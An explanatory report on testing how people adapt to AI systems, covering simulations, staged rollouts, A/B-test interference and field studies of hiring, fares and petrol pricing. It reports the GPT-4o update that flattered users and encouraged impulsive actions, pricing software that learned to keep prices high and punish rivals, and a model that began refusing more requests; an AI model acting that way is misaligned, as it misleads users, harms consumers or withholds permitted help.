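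Some language models hardly adapt to changes in risk. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in a game for six players, who each start with 40 units and can contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, a disaster may wipe out whatever the players have kept. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 is left with 20, while one who contributes nothing is left with 40 if disaster does not strike. So when the chance of disaster is below 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes. Four of the models still contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Several could correctly identify which choice was worth more, but contributed about the same amount regardless.

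A simulated society of such agents would settle almost immediately, and a forecaster might mistake the models' fixed habits for a stable norm. Nobody had asked these models to imitate people, however, and telling them that only their own payoff mattered made most of them pay less when there was no risk. When agents copied whichever model earned more, the model that paid least took over a population of six, but in a larger, randomly mixed population, a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

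Even the layout of the instructions can change a simulation's result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same character in a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, changing the format moved GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, but moved another model's by only one. They want researchers to vary such details before drawing conclusions, and to vary them most when a simulation will guide policy. If the simulated end state stays the same across formats, the formatting did not produce it, though it may still be wrong about how people will behave.

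### Matching people today without predicting how they will change

A simulator that reproduces today's behaviour perfectly can still be wrong about how people will adapt. For example, a forecaster might have two simulations of the city where people yield 80% of the time and a company is about to release cars that copy them. In the first, drivers treat the cars like any other driver and yield with frequency 0.32 + 0.6a, where a is how often the cars yield. In the second, drivers take some advantage of the cars and yield with frequency 0.2 + 0.6a. Both simulations match every record from before the release, because those records contain no self-driving cars. After repeated retraining, yielding stays at 80% in the first and falls to 50% in the second. More data from before the release would not help the forecaster choose between them, which is Lucas's point about economic models.

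Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, measured the size of this problem using an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing beliefs and behaviour about climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models predicted each participant's responses from a personal profile. Their errors were only 7% larger than those of standard regressions fitted to the human data. But their errors in predicting how much each intervention changed people's responses were 2.1 times as large as the regressions' errors. How accurately the models predicted a country's responses was almost unrelated to how accurately they predicted the effects there (correlation 0.10).

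Li and Ji then picked the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as an evaluator could do before a release. In eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, this prompt made the estimated effects less accurate. The average error in Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of what people would do rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. The models also overstated the link between belief and action. The correlation was 0.11 among the participants but between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulated responses, depending on the prompt. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones may do better.

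Another test was more encouraging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a survey of how researchers validate such simulations, describes a test on 70 survey experiments in which the effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.94 with the real ones. Predictions that were all three times too big would still correlate perfectly, so language models may be better at picking the most persuasive of several messages than at estimating how much it will persuade people. Both tests also cover only how individuals respond to a message, not how they change over months of practice or as their neighbours change too.

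People who use simulations may not make this distinction. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) found that policymakers in an emergency planning project who had checked simulated behaviour in everyday situations also trusted it in new ones. Li and Ji's results are a reason not to extend trust in this way.

### Few comparisons with what people later did

The obvious way to test a simulation of how people will adapt is to compare its forecast with what they later do. For Vezhnevets and colleagues, the gold standard is new data that could not have influenced the model. Very few researchers have made this comparison. The systematic review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) calls validation a key weakness of simulations with language-model agents. No published study seems to have simulated how people would adapt to a particular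 AI system and then checked the forecast after the system's release.

The nearest attempt is *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, in which Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) simulated how residents of the United Arab Emirates responded to COVID-19 restrictions. They fitted the simulation to data on people's movements from April 2020 to March 2021 and tested it on dates from October 2021 onwards. Its average error over six kinds of place was 21% lower than a standard statistical model's.

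That advantage comes entirely from workplaces, where the statistical model did extremely badly. The simulation did worse than the statistical model for three of the six kinds of place, and its average error was 18% higher across the five kinds other than workplaces. The test used ten simulated people and ten dates. The language model came out years after the period it was predicting, so its training data may have included accounts of what happened.

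Laboratory data on people adapting to one another would be another source of tests. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) trains and tests simulated travellers on data from an experiment in which 15 people chose routes for 160 rounds. At least six of them changed their habits substantially, so a simulator has to reproduce these changes as well as average behaviour. However, the experiment does not test how people adapt to a new technology, such as a navigation app introduced halfway through.

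### Whether better AI will make better simulations

Leibo argues in his talk that agent-based modelling is the right approach because it will improve as AI does. Better agents would let evaluators simulate more of the world. This is partly plausible, because a more capable model can keep track of a longer history and may find a way to exploit a system that a weaker model would miss.

But capability alone may not be enough. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, stronger models were not reliably closer to people. The models that Huynh and colleagues tested often identified the choice that paid more but did not make it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* suggests that models fall short because developers train them to follow instructions and please users, not to reproduce the full range of human behaviour. Training a model specifically to imitate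 users might help, though the four such models that Zhou and colleagues tested, at least three of which were small, did worse than the best general-purpose models.

Trivedi and colleagues, including Leibo, also reject the idea that scale will solve the problem, because people may think one step beyond what any simulation models. This does not rule out the use Leibo has in mind, and their paper lists Concordia among the current tools for dynamic evaluation.

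To find out whether simulated people adapt as real people do, forecasters would need to simulate the end states with a language model whose training data end before a release, and publish the results before the release too. They should predict changes in behaviour, since matching current levels proves little. Researchers could run quicker tests on past releases. For example, they could use a model whose training data don't mention Waymo's more assertive driving to forecast how other drivers would respond to it. Only older models qualify, but researchers could still check whether the better ones made better forecasts, as Leibo's argument implies they should.

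One correct prediction would be weak evidence that a simulation works. Over 20 releases, someone guessing at random whether a behaviour would rise or fall would have only about a 2% chance of being right 15 or more times. Beating random guessing is still a weak test, because the direction of a change is often easy to guess. A simulation should also have to beat the forecasts of teachers, traffic engineers and others who know the people involved.

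## Staged rollouts and experiments during deployment

A developer who distrusts simulated people can test a system on real ones. In a *staged rollout*, the developer releases the system to perhaps 1% of users, watches what happens, and then expands to 5%, 10% and so on until everyone has it. If a problem appears at 5%, the developer can stop the rollout before it reaches the other 95%.

Rollouts are good at finding rare faults. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations will probably not show up in a laboratory test of 1,000, but it should appear about ten times in a rollout of a million. A rollout can also show how users, competitors and officials react, if the stages last long enough for them to do so and the developer looks for their reactions.

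At each stage, developers often run an *A/B test*. They randomly choose which users get the new version (the *treated* users) and compare them with a *control group* that keeps the old one. Because assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups should come from the new version. This reasoning assumes there is no *interference*, which occurs when one user's treatment affects other users' outcomes.

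In *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, Wager and Xu (2019) use a college tuition subsidy to show how a small trial can mislead. In the trial, the subsidy persuades more people to enrol, partly because graduates earn more than others. If every school leaver gets the subsidy, more graduates compete for the same jobs, their pay advantage shrinks, and college becomes less attractive. They cite work by Heckman and colleagues (1998) in which ignoring this effect would put the estimate off by a factor of about ten. The trial measures the benefit of a subsidy that few others have, just as an A/B test of an AI system can measure the gain from using it before most other people do.

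### Five bookings for one dinner

Leibo sets his story about restaurant bookings in Granary Square, London, where he imagines tables are hard to get. An assistant can book many tables and let its user choose later, which hardly anyone would bother to do by hand.

Suppose each assistant books five tables and cancels four, while people without an assistant book one table and keep it. Choosing among five tables is worth $10 to a diner. Restaurants allow free cancellations until a quarter of all bookings are cancelled, and then charge $10 per cancellation.

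| Diners with an assistant | Bookings per 1,000 diners | Cancellations | Share of bookings cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,040 | 40 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 1,200 | 200 | 16.7% |
| 8% | 1,320 | 320 | 24.2% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 400 | 28.6% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |

If a is the share of diners with an assistant, the share of bookings cancelled is 4a/(1 + 4a), which reaches a quarter when a is about 8.3%. An A/B test with 1% of diners measures the assistant's value at $10 a dinner, and no restaurant notices a change. A test at 5% gives the same result. At 10%, the fee takes effect, and the assistants go back to booking one table because even one spare booking now costs as much as the full choice of tables is worth.

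An A/B test after that point finds no difference between people with and without an assistant, but this doesn't show that the assistant has had no effect. Anyone who falls ill and has to cancel now pays $10, whether or not they have an assistant, and comparing the two groups can't detect a loss that falls equally on both. To detect it, the company would have to compare diners with those of an earlier month or another town.

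A staged rollout could still have given a warning. Cancellations rise from 4% to 17% of bookings between the first two stages, and the company could have asked restaurants how many they would tolerate. But the company would have had to count cancellations as well as ask users whether they were happy. Stage sizes also matter. Stages of 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% would reveal the restaurants' response halfway through, but not the response of pedestrians who start crossing only when 90% of cars are self-driving.

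*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) gives a general formula for this error:

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

Here ρ is the share of people treated, and τ_exp(ρ) is the difference measured in the experiment at that share. τ* is the difference between a world where everyone has the new system and one where everyone has the old system, once people's behaviour has settled in each. In the restaurant example, τ_exp(1%) is $10 and τ* is zero, or slightly below zero if we count people who fall ill. The bias is therefore at least $10.

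The bias can also be negative. The same paper points out that the people who supply a platform respond mainly to whichever policy most users have. Suppose a video platform tests an algorithm that favours long documentaries on 1% of its users. Few creators will make documentaries for so small an audience, so the algorithm may do poorly in the test even if it would do well once everyone had it.

AI systems add a further kind of interference, because treated and control users often share a model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, describes how treated users' clicks can enter the shared model and change what control users see. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. The paper gives reasons to think this problem was small in its own experiment, including that the intervention changed only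 about 0.25% of the daily recommendations that treated users received. The problem could be much larger for a chatbot company that retrains on everyone's conversations. The company could train a separate model on each group's data, but each model would then have less data.

### Treating whole towns

The restaurant company could give the assistant to everyone in some randomly chosen towns and to nobody in the others. The treated towns would soon have the fee, so the comparison with the control towns would include its effects.

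This design assumes that towns do not affect one another, so it misses the reaction of anyone who sets rules for all of them. If 1% of towns get the assistant, a national booking website has 1,040 bookings and 40 cancellations per 1,000 diners, the same as in the A/B test at 1%. The website would have no reason to change its rules until the company released the assistant everywhere.

Whole-town experiments also need many towns. Wager and Xu note that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample of at most 100 if it randomises by country. Suppose diners' satisfaction varies between towns by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for reasons unrelated to the experiment. With ten treated and ten control towns, chance would often produce a 2-point difference between the two groups, so only an effect of 4 or 5 points could be distinguished from chance, however many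 people live in each town.

On a social network, an experiment can assign groups of people who mostly interact with one another, rather than towns, to treatment or control. In simulations, *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) found that assigning whole groups reduced the bias by 87% to 89% compared with assigning individuals. About 95% of sharing stayed within the treated or the control group, up from about 50% with individual assignment. The paper also applied the method on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, but the bias is easy to measure only in a simulation, where the true effect is known.

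A company can learn more by varying the share of people it treats. It might randomly assign each town to have assistants for 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of its diners, then choose those diners at random. Comparing people within a town shows the benefit of having an assistant at that level of adoption. Comparing people without assistants across towns shows how other people's assistants affect them. This would reveal the fee and show that it first appears somewhere between 5% and 10%. But dividing the towns into more groups makes each estimate less precise, and the experiment would miss a threshold above the highest share tested.

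Companies often cannot release a system to everyone at once, so randomising the order in which towns get it takes little extra effort. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One interviewee called phased releases an underused opportunity and suggested that companies coordinate them with academics. Towns that have the system can be compared with towns still waiting for it only until the last towns get it, so a company that wants to see slow reactions has to leave long gaps between stages.

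### Switching the system on and off

A company with only one market can switch the system on and off for everyone, perhaps in alternate weeks. This prevents treated and control users from affecting each other, since everyone is in the same group at any moment. This design assumes that people react to the system within a week and return to their old behaviour within a week of losing it.

In the restaurant example, once restaurants introduce the fee, they will probably keep it through the weeks when the assistants are off, because they expect the assistants to return. The difference between weeks with and without the assistants then shrinks to zero, although both are worse than before the experiment. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem with chatbots as interference over time. What a user and a model write at one point can change what both write later, so a week with the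 old model may still reflect habits that people formed with the new one.

Ordinary variation between days is another difficulty. In Wager and Xu's example of a ride-hailing platform that changes drivers' pay from day to day, a change from rain to sun may affect profits more than the change in pay. Having more drivers doesn't help, because they all have the same weather. If profits vary by 10% from day to day and the change in pay is worth 1%, the platform would need about 800 days at each level of pay for the effect to be twice the typical error. Testing much larger changes would take fewer days, but those are expensive if they turn out badly.

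### Learning from small changes in pay

Wager and Xu propose a method that needs neither separate towns nor large changes:

1. Offer each driver slightly more or slightly less than the usual pay, chosen at random. The two halves roughly cancel out, so the total number of drivers hardly changes.
2. Measure how much more often the drivers with the higher offer work. This is one driver's response when everyone else's pay stays the same.
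3. Use a model of the market to calculate how drivers would respond if all of them got the increase.
4. Change the usual pay by a small step in the direction that looks more profitable, and repeat.

The third step corrects the error in an ordinary A/B test. Suppose that a 1% rise in expected income makes a driver 1% more likely to work, and that the number of passengers is fixed and drivers can serve them all. If everyone's pay per trip rises by 1% and x% more drivers turn up, each driver gets about x% fewer passengers, so expected income rises by only about (1 − x)%. The number of drivers rises by the same percentage, so x = 1 − x, and x is 0.5. The A/B test would have given an estimate of 1%, twice the true response.

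In a simulation, Wager and Xu started with a payment of 30 and let the method adjust it daily. It quickly settled near the best level, about 17. Trying a different payment between 10 and 30 for everyone each day also led to a reasonable answer, but the platform lost much more money because some of those payments were very bad.

The method works when people affect one another through a few totals that the platform can model, such as the number of active drivers. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) extends the idea by combining an ordinary randomised treatment with small random price changes, which show how people would respond if the treatment changed the market price. But the experimenters have to know in advance that the price is what will change. The restaurant company could learn how diners respond to cancellation fees by offering them slightly different ones, but it would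 not learn whether restaurants were about to introduce a fee.

Small daily changes also miss slow responses. Over several months, better pay may persuade people to buy a car or leave another job. If the response to 1% more income eventually grew from 1% to 9%, the same calculation would give x = 9(1 − x), or 0.9. Income per driver would rise by 0.1%. A platform that had measured only the early response would have predicted 0.5%.

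No single experiment design suits every case. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) points out that old records usually cover only one way of assigning people to treatment, so they do not show which design is best. The paper therefore compares designs in simulations with three kinds of interference: between connected users, through shared budgets, and from one period to the next. Choosing a design still requires a guess about which kind is strongest.

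### A pay rise that lasted about two months

Uber's fare changes show how quickly the first effect of a policy can fade. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied 36 American cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed the basic fare several times in every city, on different dates in different cities, so the researchers could compare cities where the fare had just changed with cities where it had not. Most of the changes were cuts, but the paper reports the effects of a 10% increase, because cuts and increases had similar effects in opposite directions.

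| Effect of a 10% fare increase | At first | After 8 weeks | Average long-run estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +6% | +1% | +0.7% (could be zero) |
| Share of working time with a passenger | no change | −10% | −7% |

Drivers worked more hours because the pay was better, while passengers took fewer trips. Each driver therefore spent more time waiting, which cancelled out nearly all of the raise. Passengers paid more, but their waiting times fell by about 6% because the nearest free car was closer. Hall and colleagues conclude that drivers probably still gained a little, since they chose to work more, and that passengers probably lost.

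A one-week trial in a few cities would have found that higher fares substantially raise drivers' earnings. An experiment that switched the fare every week would have found the same, because the market would never have had eight weeks to adjust. An A/B test within a city could have been wrong for even longer. If Uber had paid a random half of a city's drivers 10% more per trip, both halves would have waited for the same passengers, so the better-paid half would have kept earning about 10% more per hour however long the test ran.

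Uber made larger fare cuts in cities where drivers spent less time with passengers, rather than choosing cities at random. Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings or waiting times were diverging between cities before the changes, and controlling for weather, competitors and unemployment made little difference. Two of the researchers worked for Uber and owned its shares, though they had no part in setting these fares.

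Uber's own forecasts may have left out the adjustment. According to press reports that the paper reviews, its teams used spreadsheets to work out how many more trips a driver would need after a fare cut to earn as much as before. These static calculations ignored changes in how much people drove or travelled, although by the end of the period the company had hundreds of past fare changes to learn from.

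### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A test can also go wrong because the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

Before the release, the update did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of questions), and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

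The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

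OpenAI's A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, but people can like a flattering answer that leads them to a worse decision. That can explain this failure without any interference between users. The speed of the rollout also mattered, because two days left hardly any time to learn from one stage before starting the next. A pause at 5% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would still have exposed about 25 million people to the update, enough to produce many complaints. But if OpenAI had kept watching only ratings, a longer pause might just have made it more confident in the update.

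OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither gives the length or exact size of the A/B test.

A rule for blocking a launch is easier to follow if the company writes it down before it sees any results. The same is true of a *stopping rule*, which states what would make the company pause or reverse a rollout. For the restaurant assistant, the rule might be to pause if diners cancel more than 15% of bookings. The company would then have stopped at the 5% stage, before the fee arrived. The rule should also set a minimum length for each stage. Two weeks would be too short in a market that adjusts as slowly as Uber's.

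Such rules can produce false alarms. A company that checks ten measures at each of six stages, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect three false alarms from a harmless system. It could ignore small changes that disappear when it repeats the measurement, and keep the strictest limits for harm it could not undo.

### Developers who would not work without AI

A control group has to do without the system, and people who have adapted to it may refuse to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why METR could not get a reliable answer when it tried again.

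The new experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. By then many developers used agents that write and run code on their own, and more of them than before said they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

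When developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, AI looks less useful than it is. Suppose that AI cuts working time by 10% on half of all tasks and by 80% on the other half, and that all tasks take equally long by hand. The average saving is 45%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured saving is only 33%.

In METR's raw results, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, but it also names other problems that make the results hard to interpret. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so they could not say how long a task had taken. One developer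 completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

The developers' reluctance is evidence that they had adapted, but it does not show how much more they produced. The original study found that developers' beliefs about their speed could be quite wrong. In a questionnaire that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mistakes, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

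METR considered several new designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments in which everyone does the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

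Comparing two models is much easier than finding people who will give up AI, but it shows only what the newer model adds for people who already use AI. A series of such comparisons could show a gain with every new model and still not show whether developers are better off than before AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the point of comparison shifts so gradually that nobody notices how much has changed.

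Even with a perfect control group, an experiment on single tasks would not show how a company adjusts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies this by comparing 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the firms' output rose by less. With AI agents, the extra code slowed reviews. Reviewers also commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed alike. It also captures the work that a faster developer may pass on to a colleague, which METR's task times leave out.

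### Reactions that come too late or stay too long

Many reactions take longer than a rollout. Paskov and colleagues quote an expert who distinguishes how well people use AI for a task today from how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, once they had become better at using AI. An experiment at release measures only the first, but people deciding whether a model is safe often want to know the second. A company could keep a random 1% of people on the old system for several years, but the world around them would still adapt to everyone else's use of the new one, and many of them would use a competitor's product.

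A short rollout may also end before any retraining. With cars that copy human driving, it would miss most of the fall in yielding, which happens only as the company retrains. To see the whole fall, the company would have to keep measuring people's behaviour through several versions, while keeping the cars out of some towns for comparison.

The system itself may also change. Another expert told Paskov and colleagues about a model that began to refuse more requests partway through the planning of an experiment, although its name stayed the same. If everyone gets such an update at once, the experiment can still measure the effect of having a changing system, but if only some participants get it, the groups are no longer comparable. Developers could promise researchers a fixed version for the length of a study, but people outside the study would be adapting to newer ones. And if new models keep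 arriving before people settle, there may never be a settled state for the experiment to measure.

Some reactions persist after a company withdraws the system. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day, but it could not reverse decisions people had made on the withdrawn version's advice. Restaurants that introduced a cancellation fee because AI assistants overbooked might keep it for years after the assistants stopped. If a release can move people into a worse equilibrium that persists without the system, the experiment can cause the harm it was meant to detect. Starting in a few isolated towns limits that harm. Asking restaurant owners beforehand how they would respond to many cancellations is safer still, because nobody is harmed if they say they would charge a fee.

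## Field studies of hiring, pricing and medicine

Researchers can study people's slowest reactions to a system only after it has been in general use for months or years. They have done this for AI that writes job applications, software that sets petrol prices, and AI that helps doctors find growths in the bowel. A writing tool may win its user more replies while making everyone's applications less useful to employers. Pricing software may not raise a petrol station's profits until a nearby competitor uses it too. Doctors may do better with AI than without it partly because they have become worse at working without it.

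### Cover letters at the click of a button

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, such as building a web page, and workers apply with a price and a brief cover letter. In April 2023 the site added a button that writes a letter to fit the job description. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans got the button, and employers could not see who had used it.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about 5 million application letters, sent over eight months for more than 100,000 jobs. They measured *tailoring*, or how closely a letter fits the job, by the keywords it shares with the job description. They compared how results changed for workers with and without the button.

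Access to the button raised the chance of a *callback*, a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points. Workers used the button for only a minority of their letters, so the estimated gain for a letter written with it was larger, at 3.56 points, compared with a usual callback rate of 7.02%. The evidence for these gains is weak, because they are statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and the effect faded after two months.

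Comparing workers with and without access also cannot show how much of the measured gain was a loss to those without it. Workers with access sent 85% of the applications. If employers answered the same share of applications as before, a gap of 0.43 points would mean that workers with access gained about 0.07 points per application and workers without it lost about 0.36. Cui and colleagues found no sign that employers interviewed or hired more people overall, so most of the measured benefit may have been harm to workers without access.

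Employers also had less reason to trust a well-tailored letter. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. To see why, suppose that able workers write letters that score 8, that an equal number of less able workers write letters that score 5, and that the tool adds 3 points to any letter. If half of each group uses it, employers receive letters scoring 5, 8 and 11. Before the tool, every letter scoring 8 came from an able worker, but now half of them come from less able workers.

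If everyone used the tool in this example, able workers would score 11 and the others 8, and employers could tell them apart again. But the real tool improved tailoring 27% less for workers who had written the best-tailored letters before the launch than for those who had written the worst. Even if everyone used it, letters would be more alike than they were before the launch.

Employers adapted by giving slightly more weight to workers' past reviews, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews yet. The 51% figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no control group. GPT-4 had come out five weeks earlier, and applicants who pasted job descriptions into ChatGPT may have caused part of the fall.

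### A simulated market without informative letters

If letters no longer help employers find able workers, different people may get the jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated how large this effect could be, using coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 on the same website.

A language model rated each letter from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the job post and understood how complex the task was, and four concerned general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. A letter lost all its tailoring points if it differed by less than 4% from another letter by the same worker. On a small sample, the model's ratings were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' ratings were to each other.

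Before ChatGPT, a cover letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their price by $26. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for better letters fell sharply, and better letters no longer predicted which hired workers would complete the job.

To work out who loses when letters stop being informative, the researchers needed to know each worker's ability, which nobody records. They used a *structural model*, which uses people's past choices to estimate what they want and how demanding they find each option, then computes how the same people would behave in a new situation. Lucas had recommended a similar approach to economists judging a new policy. The model follows the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument that a demanding action can be a *signal* of ability if able people find it less demanding. Here the signal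 is a careful letter, which anyone could write but only able workers find worth the effort.

The estimation used data from before ChatGPT and went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate from the records how a worker's chance of getting a job depends on the price they ask and the time they spend on the application.
2. Assume that workers knew these chances and chose the best price and effort for themselves. Work backwards to the costs and ability that would explain each worker's choice.
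3. Calculate how much employers could infer about ability from a letter and a price.
4. Use employers' hiring decisions to estimate how much they would pay for ability.
5. Take the letters away, let workers compete on price alone, and find the new equilibrium.

To illustrate the second step with invented numbers, suppose a worker asks $150 and has a 5% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would cut that chance by 0.1 percentage points. Asking for another dollar gains the worker 5 cents on average (5% of $1) and loses 0.1% of the profit from the job. If $150 is the best price, the gain and the loss are equal, so the profit must be $50. The worker therefore values the time and effort the job takes at $100.

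In the estimated model, letters have a correlation of 0.55 with ability. The profile information employers can see, such as reviews, explains only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they find it harder to compete on price. When Galdin and Silbert remove the letters from the model, the most able fifth of workers get jobs 19% less often and the least able fifth get them 14% more often. Wages fall by 5% and workers are 4% worse off. Employers gain less than 1%, because lower wages more than make up for hiring less able workers.

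The changes of 19% and 14% are *counterfactual*, meaning they were calculated for a hypothetical market rather than observed on Freelancer.com. The calculation assumes that letters lose all their value, that workers had chosen their prices and effort well, and that employers find no new way to recognise ability. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because an employer who stops trusting letters could set a short test or talk to more applicants, and the model includes neither.

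The website's later data allow a rough check of the model. Between the periods before and after ChatGPT's release, the average winning price fell by 4.6%, compared with the model's prediction of 5%, and the share of jobs that employers filled fell by about 3%, compared with a prediction of 1.5%. But applications per job rose from 29 to 63, which could have lowered prices by itself. The share of filled jobs that went to the cheapest applicant fell from 24% to 16%. This seems at odds with a market that competes more on price, though it is hard to interpret with twice as many applicants. These figures also don't show whether the people who got the jobs were less able.

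### Whether AI must make letters less informative

AI could in principle make job applications more informative. If able applicants benefited much more from it than others, because they gave better instructions and caught its mistakes, the gap between good and bad cover letters would grow.

Most of the evidence so far suggests the opposite. On Freelancer.com, weak writers gained the most from AI. Cui and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2024) in which generative AI made employers and investors less accurate at judging job applications and startup pitches. The employers knew which applicants had used AI, so not knowing this cannot explain their loss of accuracy.

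The way people edit AI drafts may still carry some information. Most workers on Freelancer.com sent the AI's draft almost unchanged, but better writers tended to spend more time revising it. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer on editing than usual, the chance of an offer was 0.31 percentage points higher, about half the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. But workers may edit more carefully when a job suits them, in which case the editing itself would explain less of the difference.

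Recruiters may also ignore the parts of a cover letter that AI improves. In an experiment by economists at Tilburg University, only some job seekers could use ChatGPT while writing their letters. Recruiters from Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo then judged the letters. According to SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), the AI mainly polished generic passages, while recruiters cared about personal motivation and clear writing. The letters improved, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026), the paper on these experiments, reports that recruiters who learned about the use of AI put more value on good letters written by people. It also concludes that AI makes letters less informative, and uses a structural model to estimate the cost of worse matches.

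### Petrol stations that both use pricing software

Software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations must report every price change to the authorities, so researchers can follow prices at all of them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018 to study *margins*, the difference between a station's retail price and the wholesale price.

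No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its prices, how much it changed them, and how quickly it responded to a rival. If at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. Most such shifts happened in mid-2017, which fits the software's release.

Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant change in margins after adopting the software. In areas with two stations, margins also stayed the same if only one of them adopted it. If both did, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%. A trial at one station would therefore have shown no effect on margins.

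The second station's adoption could matter because once both stations can match a price cut within minutes, neither gains by making one. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 11 cents, earning €110 each. If one cuts its price by a cent and its rival takes a day to notice, it might sell 1,500 litres and earn €150. If the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, it still sells 1,000 litres and earns only €100. Assad and colleagues found that where both stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

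Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. This fits the laboratory experiments of Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing programs took a long time to learn to keep prices high and punish a rival that cut them. The language-model pricing agents that Trivedi and colleagues cite also overcharged. Theory does not settle what happens in a real market, because software that predicts demand better can also make it more tempting to undercut a rival, and several programs can set prices too high by making the same mistake.

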